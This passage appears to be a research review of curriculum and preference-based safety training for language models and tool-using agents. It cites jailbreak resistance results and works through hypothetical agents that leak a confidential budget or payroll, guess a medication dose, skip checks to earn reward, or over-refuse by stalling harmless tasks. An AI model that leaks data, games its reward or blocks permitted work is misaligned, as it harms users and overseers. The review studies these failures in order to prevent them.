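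The training had only small side effects. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 3.2 points for Llama and rose slightly for the other two models. Kumar and colleagues measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Models trained with Staged-Competence refused between 0% and 1.1% of these prompts, about as few as with standard DPO, so the safer models had not simply learned to refuse anything containing an alarming word.

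In an earlier abstract on the ICML website, Kumar and colleagues reported larger reductions of 16% and 20%, presumably in percentage points, and did not mention repeated seeds. The current reductions of 13.6 and 16.5 points are still large, but the difference is a reason for caution about the paper's remaining single-seed results.

The language model GPT-4o-mini judged which answers were harmful. To check it, two of the researchers labelled 200 responses without seeing its verdicts or knowing which model had written each response. They agreed with 99 of its 100 "harmful" verdicts, but considered 13 of the 100 responses it had called safe to be harmful. Kumar and colleagues conclude that these errors make their improvement look smaller than it is, which follows if the judge misses a constant share of all harmful answers. If instead 13% of the "safe" verdicts are wrong whatever the training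 method, the true rates of harmful answers would be about 33.2% for standard DPO and 21.5% for Staged-Competence, a gap of 11.7 points rather than the measured 13.6. Staged-Competence does better under either assumption, but its final model might give harmful answers considerably more often than the measured 9.9%.

### Better lessons or stronger training?

On held-out pairs from the training distribution, models trained with the five methods preferred the safe response in 84% to 91% of cases, and the methods were within about three points of each other on any one model. Curri-DPO, not Staged-Competence, scored highest on two of the three models. A developer who checked only this measure would miss the difference in harmful answers.

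The separation between safe and unsafe responses, however, was about 2.5 times as wide with Staged-Competence. Safety training often affects mainly the first few tokens of an answer, which makes it easy to get around. Kumar and colleagues also measured how much training had lowered the probability of each token in 200 unsafe responses. With Staged-Competence, the total reduction over the response was about three times as large as with standard DPO, and the average reduction from the 20th to the 100th token was 2.7 times as large.

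They describe this as deeper alignment. That is true in absolute terms, and it may well explain why the models resisted attacks better. But the effect grew by about the same factor late in the response as overall, so Staged-Competence moved the model further from its starting point throughout the response rather than shifting the effect towards later words.

The results by type of harm have the same pattern. For types that were rare in training, harmful answers fell from 29.7% to 7.5%, and for common types from 16.5% to 4.4%. Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the drop in percentage points was nearly twice as large for the rare types. As a proportion, though, the two drops are almost equal, at 75% and 73%. (These figures imply an overall rate of about 5.6% for Staged-Competence, well below the 9.9% in the main results, so they may come from different runs.)

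One would expect both findings if Staged-Competence amounts to a stronger version of the same training. Reference updates alone can have that effect. A useful comparison would be standard DPO with a lower $\beta$ or more epochs, tuned until it separates the responses as widely as Staged-Competence does. If that model were just as safe, the curriculum would be one of several ways to strengthen the training.

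### How much of the gain comes from order

The figures below, calculated from the published results for the five methods, give a rough decomposition. Each model's rate is its unweighted average over the three benchmarks.

| Method | Llama | Qwen | Yi | Average | Points below standard DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% | 23.5% | – |
| Sequential | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% | 4.2 |
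| Curri-DPO | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 19.1% | 4.5 |
| Sqrt-Competence | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% | 13.9% | 9.6 |
| Staged-Competence | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 9.9% | 13.6 |

Kumar and colleagues put the gain from Sqrt-Competence at 9.7 points, a difference due to rounding.

Sequential best isolates the effect of order, since it uses the same pairs as standard DPO, equally often and with the same fixed reference model. It lowers the average by 4.2 points, or 31% of the full improvement, and beats standard DPO in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. However, Sequential is a weak form of curriculum. If the sorted order starts again in each epoch, as seems likely, the model returns to the easiest pairs four times after reaching the hardest.

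Competence sampling looks like the most effective component, but most of its advantage comes from one model. It removes 19.4 points on Qwen but an average of 4.8 on Llama and Yi, about the same as Sequential (4.5) and Curri-DPO (4.7). It does slightly worse than Sequential on Llama. The reason for the much larger effect on Qwen is unknown.

The two components of Staged-Competence seem to work independently. Competence sampling lowers the average by 9.6 points in single-stage training and by 9.1 points in three-stage training. Adding stages and reference updates lowers it by 4.5 points without competence sampling and by 4.0 points with it. The attack results are similar. On the two attacks for which all five methods have published results, the average success rate is 34.6% with standard DPO. Sequential lowers it by 4.7 points, Curri-DPO by 7.4, competence sampling by 10.7 and Staged-Competence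 by 18.8.

These results don't prove that the easy-to-hard order causes the improvement, because Kumar and colleagues did not test any method in reverse order. If a hard-to-easy version of Sequential also beat shuffled training, the benefit would come from grouping similar pairs together, regardless of direction.

Curri-DPO's gain could also come from its updates to the reference model, since no method here combines those updates with random buckets. On helpfulness data, training in random stages did no better than ordinary DPO, which is some evidence that the sorting helped. But the reference updates in that experiment followed a different rule, and the test measured answer quality rather than safety.

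Competence sampling also shows the model easy pairs more often than hard ones, and none of the other methods has the same imbalance with the pairs in random order. The 9.6 points could therefore come mainly from training less on hard pairs, which would concern a developer whose hard pairs include near misses.

These controls would not take much compute. The main experiment's 45 training runs and their evaluations took 450 to 600 hours on a single graphics card. At that rate, adding three control methods for three models and three seeds would take another 270 to 360 hours.

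Mordig and colleagues compared both directions on reasoning problems and found no benefit. They suggest that order should matter less when a model learns surface patterns instead of the underlying rules. This may be partly true of refusals, because a model can handle many requests correctly by associating certain topics with refusing. If so, a modest effect of order, like that of Sequential, would not be surprising.

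### Could the experiment detect an effect this small?

Suppose a researcher tests one model trained in each order and wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 23.5% to 19.3%, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent test prompts needed for each model is

$$
n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}
= \frac{7.85\times(0.180+0.156)}{0.042^2}\approx 1{,}500 .
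$$

Here $p_1 = 0.235$ and $p_2 = 0.193$ are the two rates of harmful answers, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal quantiles for the chosen significance level and power. The same formula gives only about 115 prompts for detecting the full drop to 9.9%. An experiment large enough to detect the effect of the whole method can therefore be too small to detect the effect of order.

The three benchmarks contain roughly 1,300 prompts in total, a little short of the target. Testing both models on the same prompts reduces the number needed, because only the prompts on which the models behave differently carry information about the gap. If they differ on 15% of the prompts, about 670 prompts are enough. But benchmarks also tend to contain many near-duplicates, which makes the effective number of prompts smaller than the count.

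More prompts can't remove the variation between training runs. On Llama this variation is small. The gap between Sequential and standard DPO is 5.7 points, and the three benchmark rates for standard DPO have standard deviations of 1.0 to 2.4 points across seeds. On Qwen the gap is 3.7 points and the standard deviations are 5.3 to 10.3. In the worst case, where the three Qwen rates rise and fall together, a researcher would need about 33 training runs per method to detect the gap reliably, and Kumar and colleagues had three. Their evidence for an effect of order is reasonable for Llama and Yi but weak for Qwen.

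Part of the spread on Qwen may come from some random orders working much better than others. The seed determines both the starting values of the LoRA matrices and the order of the training examples, except in Sequential, where the order is fixed. Sequential's standard deviations on Qwen are only 1.9 to 2.9 points, but three runs are too few to measure a spread precisely.

### Model size, less data and earlier safety training

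All the results in this section come from single runs. Kumar and colleagues compared the Staged-Competence curriculum with standard DPO on Qwen models of three sizes. The rate of harmful answers was lower with the curriculum by 1.6 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters, 13 points at 4 billion and 29 points at 8 billion. The rate with Staged-Competence stayed between 2% and 8%, so the gap widened because standard DPO did worse on the larger models.

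That trend would be important for developers of large agents, but the evidence for it is weak. In the main experiment, the curriculum helped Qwen models more than any other family. The two smaller models also came from a different developer than the largest, and their safety training may have been removed in a different way. With three seeds and slightly less training data, the reduction at 8 billion parameters was 24.8 points instead of 29.

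The experiments with less data show how sensitive the Qwen results are. These are average rates of harmful answers over the three benchmarks, again by arithmetic:

| Method and share of the training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, 100% | 23.6% | 32.9% |
| Staged-Competence, 50% | 12.3% | 46.0% |
| Staged-Competence, 75% | 10.3% | 16.1% |
| Staged-Competence, 100% | 11.4% | 4.0% |

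Staged-Competence with three quarters of the data was safer than standard DPO with all of it. With half the data, it was still much safer on Llama but clearly worse on Qwen. Kumar and colleagues did not train standard DPO on the smaller sets, so we can't tell how much of this efficiency comes from the curriculum. Llama did about equally well with 50%, 75% and 100% of the pairs, so many of its pairs may be redundant. If so, shuffled training might also work with fewer.

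Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison on 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails, another public data set of safe and unsafe answers. Compared with standard DPO, the curriculum lowered the rate of harmful answers from 58.5% to 23.2% on Qwen and from 72.2% to 65.6% on Llama. On Llama, standard DPO had left only 22.2% harmful answers when it trained on the carefully cleaned set, which is a quarter the size of BeaverTails. The two sets differ in other ways too, since BeaverTails has about ten pairs for each prompt. Even so, the choice of data made a difference of 50 points on Llama, while the curriculum never lowered Llama's average rate by more than about 13 points in any comparison. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the BeaverTails pairs remained noisy after filtering.

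Most developers will start from a model that already has safety training, and the curriculum had little left to improve in such models. On the original releases of the three models, an average of 2.1% of answers were harmful after standard DPO and 1.3% after Staged-Competence. The largest improvement was on SORRY-Bench with Llama, from 6.7% to 3.8%. The direction agrees with the main experiment, but with one run per method, differences of this size could easily be chance.

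Kumar and colleagues name three limits of their work. They used LoRA throughout, and full fine-tuning would give a model more capacity to overwrite what it learned early. They tested no model above 9 billion parameters, and they tried only one small sentence encoder for the difficulty score. A search in October 2026 found no independent replication.

### Changing the loss instead of the order

The curriculum's advantage also depends on how strong the baseline is. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue from a gradient analysis that the DPO loss is poorly suited to learning refusals. They split it into two objectives, one that trains the model to refuse even after it has begun an unsafe answer and one that makes it unlearn harmful content. Kumar and colleagues point out that their curriculum could be combined with losses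 of this kind, but all their experiments use the standard loss. A better loss might achieve much of the same improvement on shuffled pairs, or it might add to the curriculum's gains.

Several methods from 2026 likewise leave the pairs unsorted and adjust how strongly each part of the data affects the model. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) find that models often learn one response in a pair better than the other. They attribute overfitting in safety training to this imbalance and correct the imbalance by changing the relative strength of the updates on the two responses.

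*CompassDPO* (2026) works on whole batches. It weakens updates that conflict with the general direction in which the model is becoming safer, and it stops a few extreme pairs from dominating a batch. Across four models, it had the best overall results among the DPO variants compared. Like a curriculum, it addresses the problem that hard or faulty pairs can disturb early training. But it could also weaken useful updates from near misses, which may conflict with the general direction because they correct a crude rule.

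The closest alternative to a curriculum is *Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026). It starts from the observation that a model can look safe on average while remaining unsafe for a few types of harm. In Kumar and colleagues' results, for example, harmful answers after Staged-Competence had fallen to 1.4% for hate and violence but were still at 15.0% for political campaigning and 18.7% for unqualified professional advice.

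*Cat-DPO* gives each type of harm its own safety margin. The margin becomes stricter while the model still produces unsafe answers of that type and looser once it has caught up. A simple loss with a required margin shows how this can redirect training:

$$
\mathcal{L}_c = -\log\sigma(\mu-\gamma_c).
$$

Here $\mu$ is the implicit margin of a pair and $\gamma_c$ is the margin required for category $c$. This is a common form, used for illustration; Yang and colleagues derive their margins from an optimisation problem with a separate constraint for each category. The weight of the pair in the gradient becomes $\sigma(\gamma_c-\mu)$. A pair with $\mu = 2$ has a weight of 0.12 when $\gamma_c$ is 0 and 0.5 when $\gamma_c$ is 2. Training therefore continues to update the model on a category it hasn't mastered, even when the stored pairs for that category already look well learned.

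Like a curriculum, *Cat-DPO* adapts training to difficulty, but it uses every category throughout. Yang and colleagues compared it with six other methods on two language models and report better overall helpfulness and harmlessness, and a smaller gap between the best and worst categories. An agent developer could apply the idea by treating blatant violations and near misses as separate categories and raising the required margin for near misses as long as the agent keeps committing them. Nobody appears to have tried this, or to have compared *Cat-DPO* with an easy-to-hard curriculum.

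### From refusing requests to acting safely

A model could refuse every prompt in AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI and still email the budget to the contractor. The employee's request is legitimate, so the agent has to carry out most of the task and notice the one step it should ask about before taking.

Kumar and colleagues' training pairs contain little that resembles this step. They kept a pair only if GPT-4o-mini rated the chosen response safe and the rejected response unsafe, under a policy covering dangerous content, hate speech, sexual material and harassment. The policy doesn't cover sending a file to a mailing list, so GPT-4o-mini would probably have rated trajectory C safe and the pair would have been discarded. Nearly all the remaining unsafe answers are therefore recognisable as unsafe from the text alone, so even the hard examples in this curriculum are fairly blatant violations.

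The timing of the decision also differs. A chat model usually decides whether to refuse in its first sentence, after reading the whole request, while the office agent decides only after several tool calls. Kumar and colleagues limited their training examples to 1,024 tokens, which a single tool output can exceed. Making a model more resistant to unsafe wording in the first hundred tokens of an answer may not help an agent whose only mistake is sending a polite email to the wrong address.

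The low over-refusal rates don't transfer easily to agents either. An agent can also over-refuse by stopping halfway through a safe task or asking for permission it doesn't need. XSTest would not detect an agent that questioned the employee about every mailing list, even those with no outsiders.

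## Experiments on order in training agents for task success

Several research groups have trained agents on multi-step tasks, such as fetching objects in a simulated house, in order from easy to hard. They measured whether the agents finished the tasks, but not whether they acted safely along the way. One group applied DPO to parts of agent trajectories, which is closer to a safety curriculum for agents than any experiment on chat models.

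### A curriculum over parts of trajectories

Gao, Sun and colleagues call their method Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL). They run GPT-4o on the training tasks and keep only the trajectories that earn a high final reward. They then train a smaller model, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, to imitate these expert trajectories. DPO starts from this trained model and uses a frozen copy of it as the reference model.

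HPL next cuts each expert trajectory into action groups. Gao, Sun and colleagues tried four ways of doing this:

- three groups of equal length;
- groups of three steps each;
- a cut wherever the reference agent is unusually uncertain about its next action;
- cuts chosen by GPT-4o, which divides the trajectory into subtasks such as finding an object or operating an appliance.

The reference agent then produces a rival for each group, so every rejected group is something this agent actually did. Five continuations per group give the reward gap. An easy pair in HPL contains a mistake that the agent makes and that makes it very likely to fail the task, whereas an office agent would almost never produce trajectory A (payroll on a public link).

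The pairs go into a grid by length and reward gap, and training opens the grid in three phases. These are the boundaries for ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks:

| Group length | Gap above 0.7 | Gap from 0.4 to 0.7 | Gap below 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 steps | From phase 1 | From phase 2 | Phase 3 |
| 4 to 6 steps | From phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 3 |
| More than 6 steps | Phase 3 | Phase 3 | Phase 3 |

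An ALFWorld run either succeeds or fails, so with five continuations the gap is always a multiple of 0.2. Only pairs with a measured gap of 0.8 or 1 count as easy.

The curriculum covers just one part of the training loss. In phase $s$, the loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}^{(s)} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{trajectory}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{group}}^{(s)} .
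$$

The trajectory term applies DPO to whole trajectories. The step term applies DPO to what follows when the reference agent replaces the expert's action at one step. Both terms use pairs of every difficulty from the first batch onward, so even in phase 1 the agent trains on mixed difficulties alongside the easy action groups. The imitation term keeps raising the probability of the expert's actions, which probably also limits likelihood displacement.

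### What the curriculum added

Gao, Sun and colleagues tested the curriculum against a static version that trains on all the action groups from the start. They used ALFWorld, the simulated shop WebShop and the database environment InterCode-SQL. The four middle columns show success rates for the 7-billion-parameter model. The averages also include the mean rewards on WebShop and InterCode-SQL.

| Order of action groups | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop | InterCode-SQL | Average, 7B | Average, 1.5B |
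|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 75.71 | 82.84 | 33.00 | 68.50 | 65.30 | 57.58 |
| By length only | 82.14 | 85.07 | 34.00 | 67.50 | 66.74 | 57.52 |
| By reward gap only | 81.43 | 85.82 | 34.50 | 68.00 | 66.94 | 58.25 |
| By both | 83.57 | 86.57 | 34.50 | 69.00 | 67.81 | 58.73 |

The reward gap is closer than length to how obvious a mistake is. Sorting by reward gap alone raised the average by 1.6 points for the larger model and 0.7 for the smaller one. Sorting by length alone helped only the larger model.

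More than three quarters of the larger model's gain from the full curriculum came from ALFWorld. The model solved 11 more of the 140 ALFWorld tasks in familiar rooms and 5 more of the 134 in new ones. It completed only 3 more of the 200 shopping tasks and 1 more of the 200 database tasks.

The ablation table has no error bars, and its ALFWorld scores for full HPL match those from a single run. In the main results, which use three seeds, the average score has a standard deviation of 0.47 for the larger model and 0.63 for the smaller one. If mixed training varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.7 for the larger model and 0.9 for the smaller one. The larger model's gain of 2.5 points is well above that, but the smaller model's gain of 1.15 could easily be chance. The advantage of using both axes instead of the reward gap alone could also easily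 be chance at either size.

How the trajectories were cut mattered about as much as the order. The figures above use GPT-4o's cuts. When HPL instead divided each trajectory into three equal parts, the larger model averaged 65.20 with the full curriculum, no better than mixed training with GPT-4o's cuts.

Because the reference model stays fixed, reference updates can't explain the gain, as they might in Kumar and colleagues' staged methods. But order and exposure are still mixed together, since the easiest cell of the grid is in use in all three phases. Suppose that the cells hold equal numbers of pairs, the phases are equally long and each batch is a random draw from the open cells. The easiest cell then receives

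$$
\tfrac13\left(1+\tfrac13+\tfrac19\right)=\tfrac{13}{27}\approx 48\%
$$

of the draws, compared with 11% in mixed training. Each of the six cells that open last receives under 4%. If each phase instead makes one full pass through its open cells, the hard pairs keep their normal exposure, but the curriculum trains on 44% more action groups in total than one pass of mixed training. The paper does not give the phase lengths. The experiment has neither an equal-exposure control nor a reversed run.

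Gao, Sun and colleagues also show that success on ALFWorld rose from phase to phase. In the later phases, the gains were largest on longer tasks, such as cleaning an object before putting it away. An agent in mixed training would also improve over time, so the rise isn't evidence that the phases caused the improvement.

### Both directions in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks itself and training makes its more successful attempts more likely. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison that includes mixed training and both sorted orders. They used five environments: ALFWorld, WebShop, a question-answering task with a search engine, a crafting game and a grid world. They split the tasks in each environment into an easy half and a hard half by how well an untrained 7-billion-parameter model did on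 them. The table gives the average score over the five environments, calculated from the published results.

| Training tasks | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy only | 73.5 | 75.5 |
| Hard only | 74.5 | 78.9 |
| Mixed | 76.4 | 78.9 |
| Easy, then hard | 77.4 | 79.1 |
| Hard, then easy | 75.7 | 76.9 |

Training on easy tasks before hard ones scored higher than the reverse order in nine of ten comparisons, by about 2 points on average. If order made no difference and the comparisons were independent, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. Easy-to-hard training also scored higher than mixed training in seven of ten comparisons, but a split like that would be unsurprising if neither method were better. Its average lead over mixed training was 1.0 point for the smaller model and 0.2 for the larger one. Xi and colleagues conclude that curriculum learning improves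 performance, but their results show only that a developer who trains in two blocks should put the hard block last, and that mixing the tasks does about as well.

The larger model did as well when trained on hard tasks alone as on the full mixture, so the easy tasks contributed little by the end of training. However, the published scores have no error bars, and one entry is inconsistent. With mixed training, the larger model scored 97.7% on easy ALFWorld tasks and 97.2% on hard ones, but 92.0% overall. This report uses the overall figure, which also appears elsewhere in the paper. If the two separate scores are correct instead, mixed training beat the curriculum on ALFWorld as well.

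Easy tasks have an advantage in reinforcement learning that they lack in DPO. Xi and colleagues use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the agent attempts each task several times and training compares the rewards. The signal for attempt $k$ is

$$
A^{(k)}=\frac{R^{(k)}-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)+\epsilon},
$$

where $R^{(k)}$ is its reward and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every $A^{(k)}$ is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time fails all of its eight attempts in 66% of cases. On an easier task with a 50% success rate, this happens in 0.4% of cases.

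In reasoning experiments, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that easy tasks helped learning start because they gave frequent rewards, but that too much training on them hurt performance on harder tasks. DPO doesn't need easy pairs to get started, because every pair, including one with a near miss, has a weight of 0.5 at the first update. A safety curriculum with DPO may therefore bring smaller gains than curricula in reinforcement learning do.

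Mordig and colleagues found no effect of example order in experiments that included reinforcement learning. They conclude that feedback on whether an answer is correct matters far more than the order of examples.

### Other agent curricula

A supervised training experiment on agents that work in a computer terminal found no benefit from training in stages. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) compared mixed training with a two-stage curriculum on an 8-billion-parameter model. Mixed training scored 13.0 ± 2.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and the curriculum scored 10.4 ± 1.7. The gap is small compared with the uncertainty. The result is also evidence about staging more than about difficulty, because the curriculum grouped tasks by whether they were adapted from existing data sets or newly generated, not by how hard they were.

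Choosing which examples to train on can have a larger effect than ordering them in either direction had in Xi and colleagues' experiment. *MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to make correct tool calls. Before each pass, it picks examples near the current average difficulty and adds the hardest 30% of those above that range. As the model improves, it updates the difficulty estimates using the model's recent rewards. Accuracy on API-Bank, a test of tool use, was 72.2% with this selection and 66.7% when the model trained on all the data in every pass. On a second benchmark, BFCL V3, the figures were 62.9% and 59.6%.

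Training only on the easier-than-average examples or only on the harder ones did worse than the combination, and so did leaving out the hardest group. This fits Bengio and colleagues' suggestion that a learner does best on examples near the limit of what it can already do. But the method changes which examples the model sees, so it is not a test of order.

Some curriculum experiments lack the baseline needed to isolate the effect of order. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) found that performance fell without its adaptive curriculum, especially in multi-turn conversations. But the version without a curriculum trained only at the highest difficulty, so the experiment doesn't show whether the curriculum works better than training on mixed difficulties.

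In *DSMentor* (2025), a data-science agent works through tasks in a set order and retrieves earlier solutions as examples for later ones. Easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy order both beat random order, and easy-to-hard usually did better than hard-to-easy. The model's parameters never change, so the results provide little evidence about the order of training updates.

*Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines difficulty by where the agent starts. Training begins near the end of a successful trajectory, where few steps remain, and moves the starting point back until the agent can do the whole task. Training then extends to situations the agent reaches on its own. On WebShop, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 68.8% of tasks after the backward stage alone and 74.7% after both stages. Assigning separate credit to the early and late parts of each attempt raised this to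 80.2%. Du and colleagues did not test a version that mixes starting points throughout training, so how much the order contributed is unknown.

Their measurements show a possible drawback of starting with easy cases. During the backward stage, the average number of different situations the agent reached in each group of eight attempts fell from 4.1 to 2.2. The agent had settled on a narrow way of doing each task, and the number rose again only when training moved beyond the recorded trajectories. Training on blatant violations first could similarly narrow an agent's behaviour, for instance to avoiding public links.

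In the budget example, this approach would put C before B. The agent would first practise the last decision, with the mailing list already open, and later practise the decision to open it. A near miss can therefore come first in a curriculum if its difficult step is the last one.

### From finishing tasks to acting safely

A developer could reuse parts of HPL for safety, but not its task reward. Same-history pairs work for unsafe acts as well as clumsy ones, and the three-phase schedule keeps blatant cases in training as it adds near misses.

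With task success as the reward, HPL would leave out some near misses and might even teach them. It forms a whole-trajectory pair only if the agent's trajectory earns less than the expert's. C delivers the budget, so it would earn the full reward and could never be the rejected trajectory in such a pair. The corrected trajectory stops to ask, so it would probably fail the filter for expert trajectories. If GPT-4o had behaved as in C, its trajectory would pass the filter, and the agent would learn to imitate it.

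The underlying difference is that a weak step in an ordinary task usually lowers the chance of success by degrees. An agent that looks in the wrong cabinet has used one of its 30 turns and can still look in the right one. By contrast, it can't recall an email to an outside contractor. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of acting unsafely at each of 30 steps. Then

$$
1-0.99^{30}\approx 26\%
$$

of its runs contain at least one unsafe act, yet its success rate might not fall at all.

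A task reward can miss even a blatant violation. The reward in *MATCH* gives credit for each required tool call and ignores any extra calls. An agent that shared the budget correctly and then posted the payroll on a public link would get the same reward as one that only shared the budget. Liu and colleagues give credit for correct arguments only if the agent has chosen the right tool. A safety reward could similarly give credit for the task only if no step was unsafe, but like the leak-or-no-leak outcome, it couldn't sort A, B and C.

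Successful trajectories can also contain bad steps. In *SWE-Lego* (2026), which trains agents to fix software, trajectories that resolve an issue often include failed attempts and malformed tool calls. The method leaves those steps out of the training loss and orders the trajectories by increasing difficulty. Expert trajectories for safety training would need the same step-by-step inspection.

Training for task success could even strengthen some unsafe habits. When Xi and colleagues sorted their trained agents' failures by cause, more than 10% in every setting came from confirmation bias, in which an overconfident agent neglects to verify its conclusions. Training also made the agents quicker. After training on easy tasks, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 4.2 turns in the grid world, down from 10.8. Taking fewer turns is an improvement in a grid world, but an office agent could learn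 to skip opening a mailing list to see who is on it, because that check takes a turn and adds nothing to the reward if the reward depends only on delivering the file.

Xi and colleagues' results on forgetting are more encouraging for training in stages. An agent trained on WebShop and then on the crafting game scored 86.3 on WebShop afterward, down from 86.5. Longer sequences of environments caused more forgetting in ALFWorld and the search task. These agents learned from their own new attempts, whereas DPO uses stored trajectories, so an agent might forget more under a DPO curriculum that drops its early pairs.

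## How agent safety training handles easy and hard negatives today

Developers control the difficulty of agent safety training mainly by choosing which unsafe trajectories to use. Five pipelines from 2026 make this choice in different ways, but their papers describe no schedule that moves from blatant violations to near misses. Some pipelines train on a fixed set of stored examples. Others let the agent attempt tasks during training and learn from its mistakes, which could move it from obvious errors to subtle ones without a planned schedule.

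### Which unsafe trajectories enter the training set

Plaut keeps a pair only if the safety scores of its two trajectories differ by at least 2 points. The scores reflect the likelihood and severity of harm, not how subtle the error is, so this filter may not exclude near misses.

| Safety score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 3 | Almost no chance of harm |
| 2 | Mild harm is possible |
| 1 | Mild harm is likely, or severe harm is possible |
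| 0 | Severe harm is likely |

A rejected trajectory with a score of 2 can never form a pair, because it would need a chosen trajectory that scores 4, and none does. Subtle errors with serious consequences can still appear in pairs. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't give the amount. The agent finds the patient's medication record, guesses 1,500 mg and updates the order. Much of this looks competent, and the main fault is the guessed dose. The trajectory scored 1, so it can form a pair with one in which the agent asks for the dose.

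Trajectory C, in which the agent emails the budget to the contractor with a warning, would probably stay in the training data as well. The scoring instructions treat sharing confidential information with unauthorised people as severe harm, so an evaluator who recognised the contractor as unauthorised would give C a 0 or 1, not the 2 assumed in the budget example. Plaut's evaluators also receive a list of possible risks for each task, which the agent doesn't see, so they are more likely to notice such faults. The filter left 11,073 safety pairs with one evaluator's scores and 13,380 with the other's. Each safety training run went through its pairs once.

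Lee and colleagues do not filter by difficulty in *SafeBranch*, but their counts show how often a violation depends on context. They detected 853 violations in 608 episodes of household tasks and built 743 distinct candidate pairs. In 390 of these pairs (52%), an observer needs information from an earlier step to see why the rejected action is unsafe. A judge model accepted 675 candidates, and the researchers reduced these to 633 after their own review. They trained on the 475 pairs that came from training tasks.

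Context-dependent violations were also hard to correct. After the rollback, only 255 of the 390 new runs avoided the same hazard. The filters removed 110 candidates in total, so at least 25 of the 135 failed corrections stayed in the pool. Some of these may still be good training pairs, because the agent can choose the right action at the rollback step and repeat the mistake later.

*SafeBranch* also unintentionally filters out difficult examples, because it relies on the agent to produce the safe action itself. On SafetyALFRED, a second household benchmark, Lee and colleagues gave the agent a hint naming the type of hazard and kept a pair only if the agent's new action matched the recorded safe one. Even with the hint, the agent never produced a match for food spoilage or falls, so the training set had no examples of either. After training, accuracy stayed at 7.9% on spoilage and rose only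 from 0% to 7.8% on falls, while it rose from 3.4% to 42.8% on property damage.

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues comes close to testing training on easy cases alone. They normally delete the critic's feedback from each pair before training, but here they left it in, so a prompt might include a hint to turn off a fan before wiping it with a wet towel. The data were otherwise identical. When tested without feedback, the agent trained with hints completed 13.8% of tasks safely, compared with 28.1% for the agent trained without them. When both agents learned only by imitating the safe actions, the figures were 0% and 21.9%.

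These agents had learned to depend on the hint. The test covered only about 30 tasks, but the result suggests that training where the danger is spelled out may not prepare an agent to notice danger on its own. Lee and colleagues did not try a curriculum, which would remove the hints later in training.

### Learning from the agent's own attempts

Agarwal and colleagues train agents with reinforcement learning, so the unsafe examples change as the agent changes. Their method, MOSAIC, teaches the agent to make a plan, write a safety check when one seems useful, and then act or refuse. The agent attempts each task four times, and a judge model compares the complete trajectories two at a time. The main part of the reward for attempt $i$ is the number of comparisons it wins:

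$$
R(\tau_i)=\sum_{j\neq i}P(\tau_i,\tau_j).
$$

$P$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Smaller terms reward correct formatting and penalise long outputs. The four attempts' scores always add up to 6, so the average is 1.5. MOSAIC uses GRPO, so training depends on whether an attempt's reward is above or below that average.

In the budget example, suppose that the judge ranks the corrected trajectory first, then C, B (no check) and A (payroll on a public link). This assumes that the judge gives C some credit for checking the list. Ignoring the smaller terms, training then treats C differently depending on the agent's other attempts:

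| Four attempts at the task | Reward for C | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected, C, B, A | 2 | More likely |
| Corrected, C, C, C | 1 | Less likely |
| C, C, C, C | 1.5 | None |

While the agent still commits the blatant violations A and B, it learns to prefer C, the subtler violation of sending the file with a warning. Once A and B are rare, the agent learns from the same reward to avoid C too, provided that it sometimes finds the corrected trajectory. The order from blatant to subtle comes from the comparisons, so training needs no difficulty score or schedule. If the developer stops training too early, the agent will have learned to do C.

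This is a good argument for mixing the training tasks when the developer can sample from the current agent. With a schedule, the developer would have to predict when the agent is ready for C, whereas the comparisons change with the agent's behavior. Fixed offline pairs can't adapt in the same way, because the DPO weight shifts training towards pairs the model hasn't learned but can't add pairs for mistakes the agent has only recently begun to make.

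Agarwal and colleagues had the judge compare trajectories because a single score may not show when an unsafe act occurred. An agent that follows a malicious instruction and stops late may get the same score as one that refuses at once. They tested this choice on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks with benign counterparts. When the judge scored trajectories individually instead, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's refusal rate on harmful tasks fell from 87% to 79%, and its harm score rose from 0.09 to 0.14. This supports comparing trajectories, though it doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

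*SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) also uses the agent's own attempts, but it updates both the model and the safety instructions and stored skills that the agent receives with each task. Another language model examines recent trajectories and proposes an edit, which stays only if the agent earns a higher reward on the same tasks without becoming less safe or less useful. The agent then learns to use this guidance, first by imitating successful runs and then through reinforcement learning.

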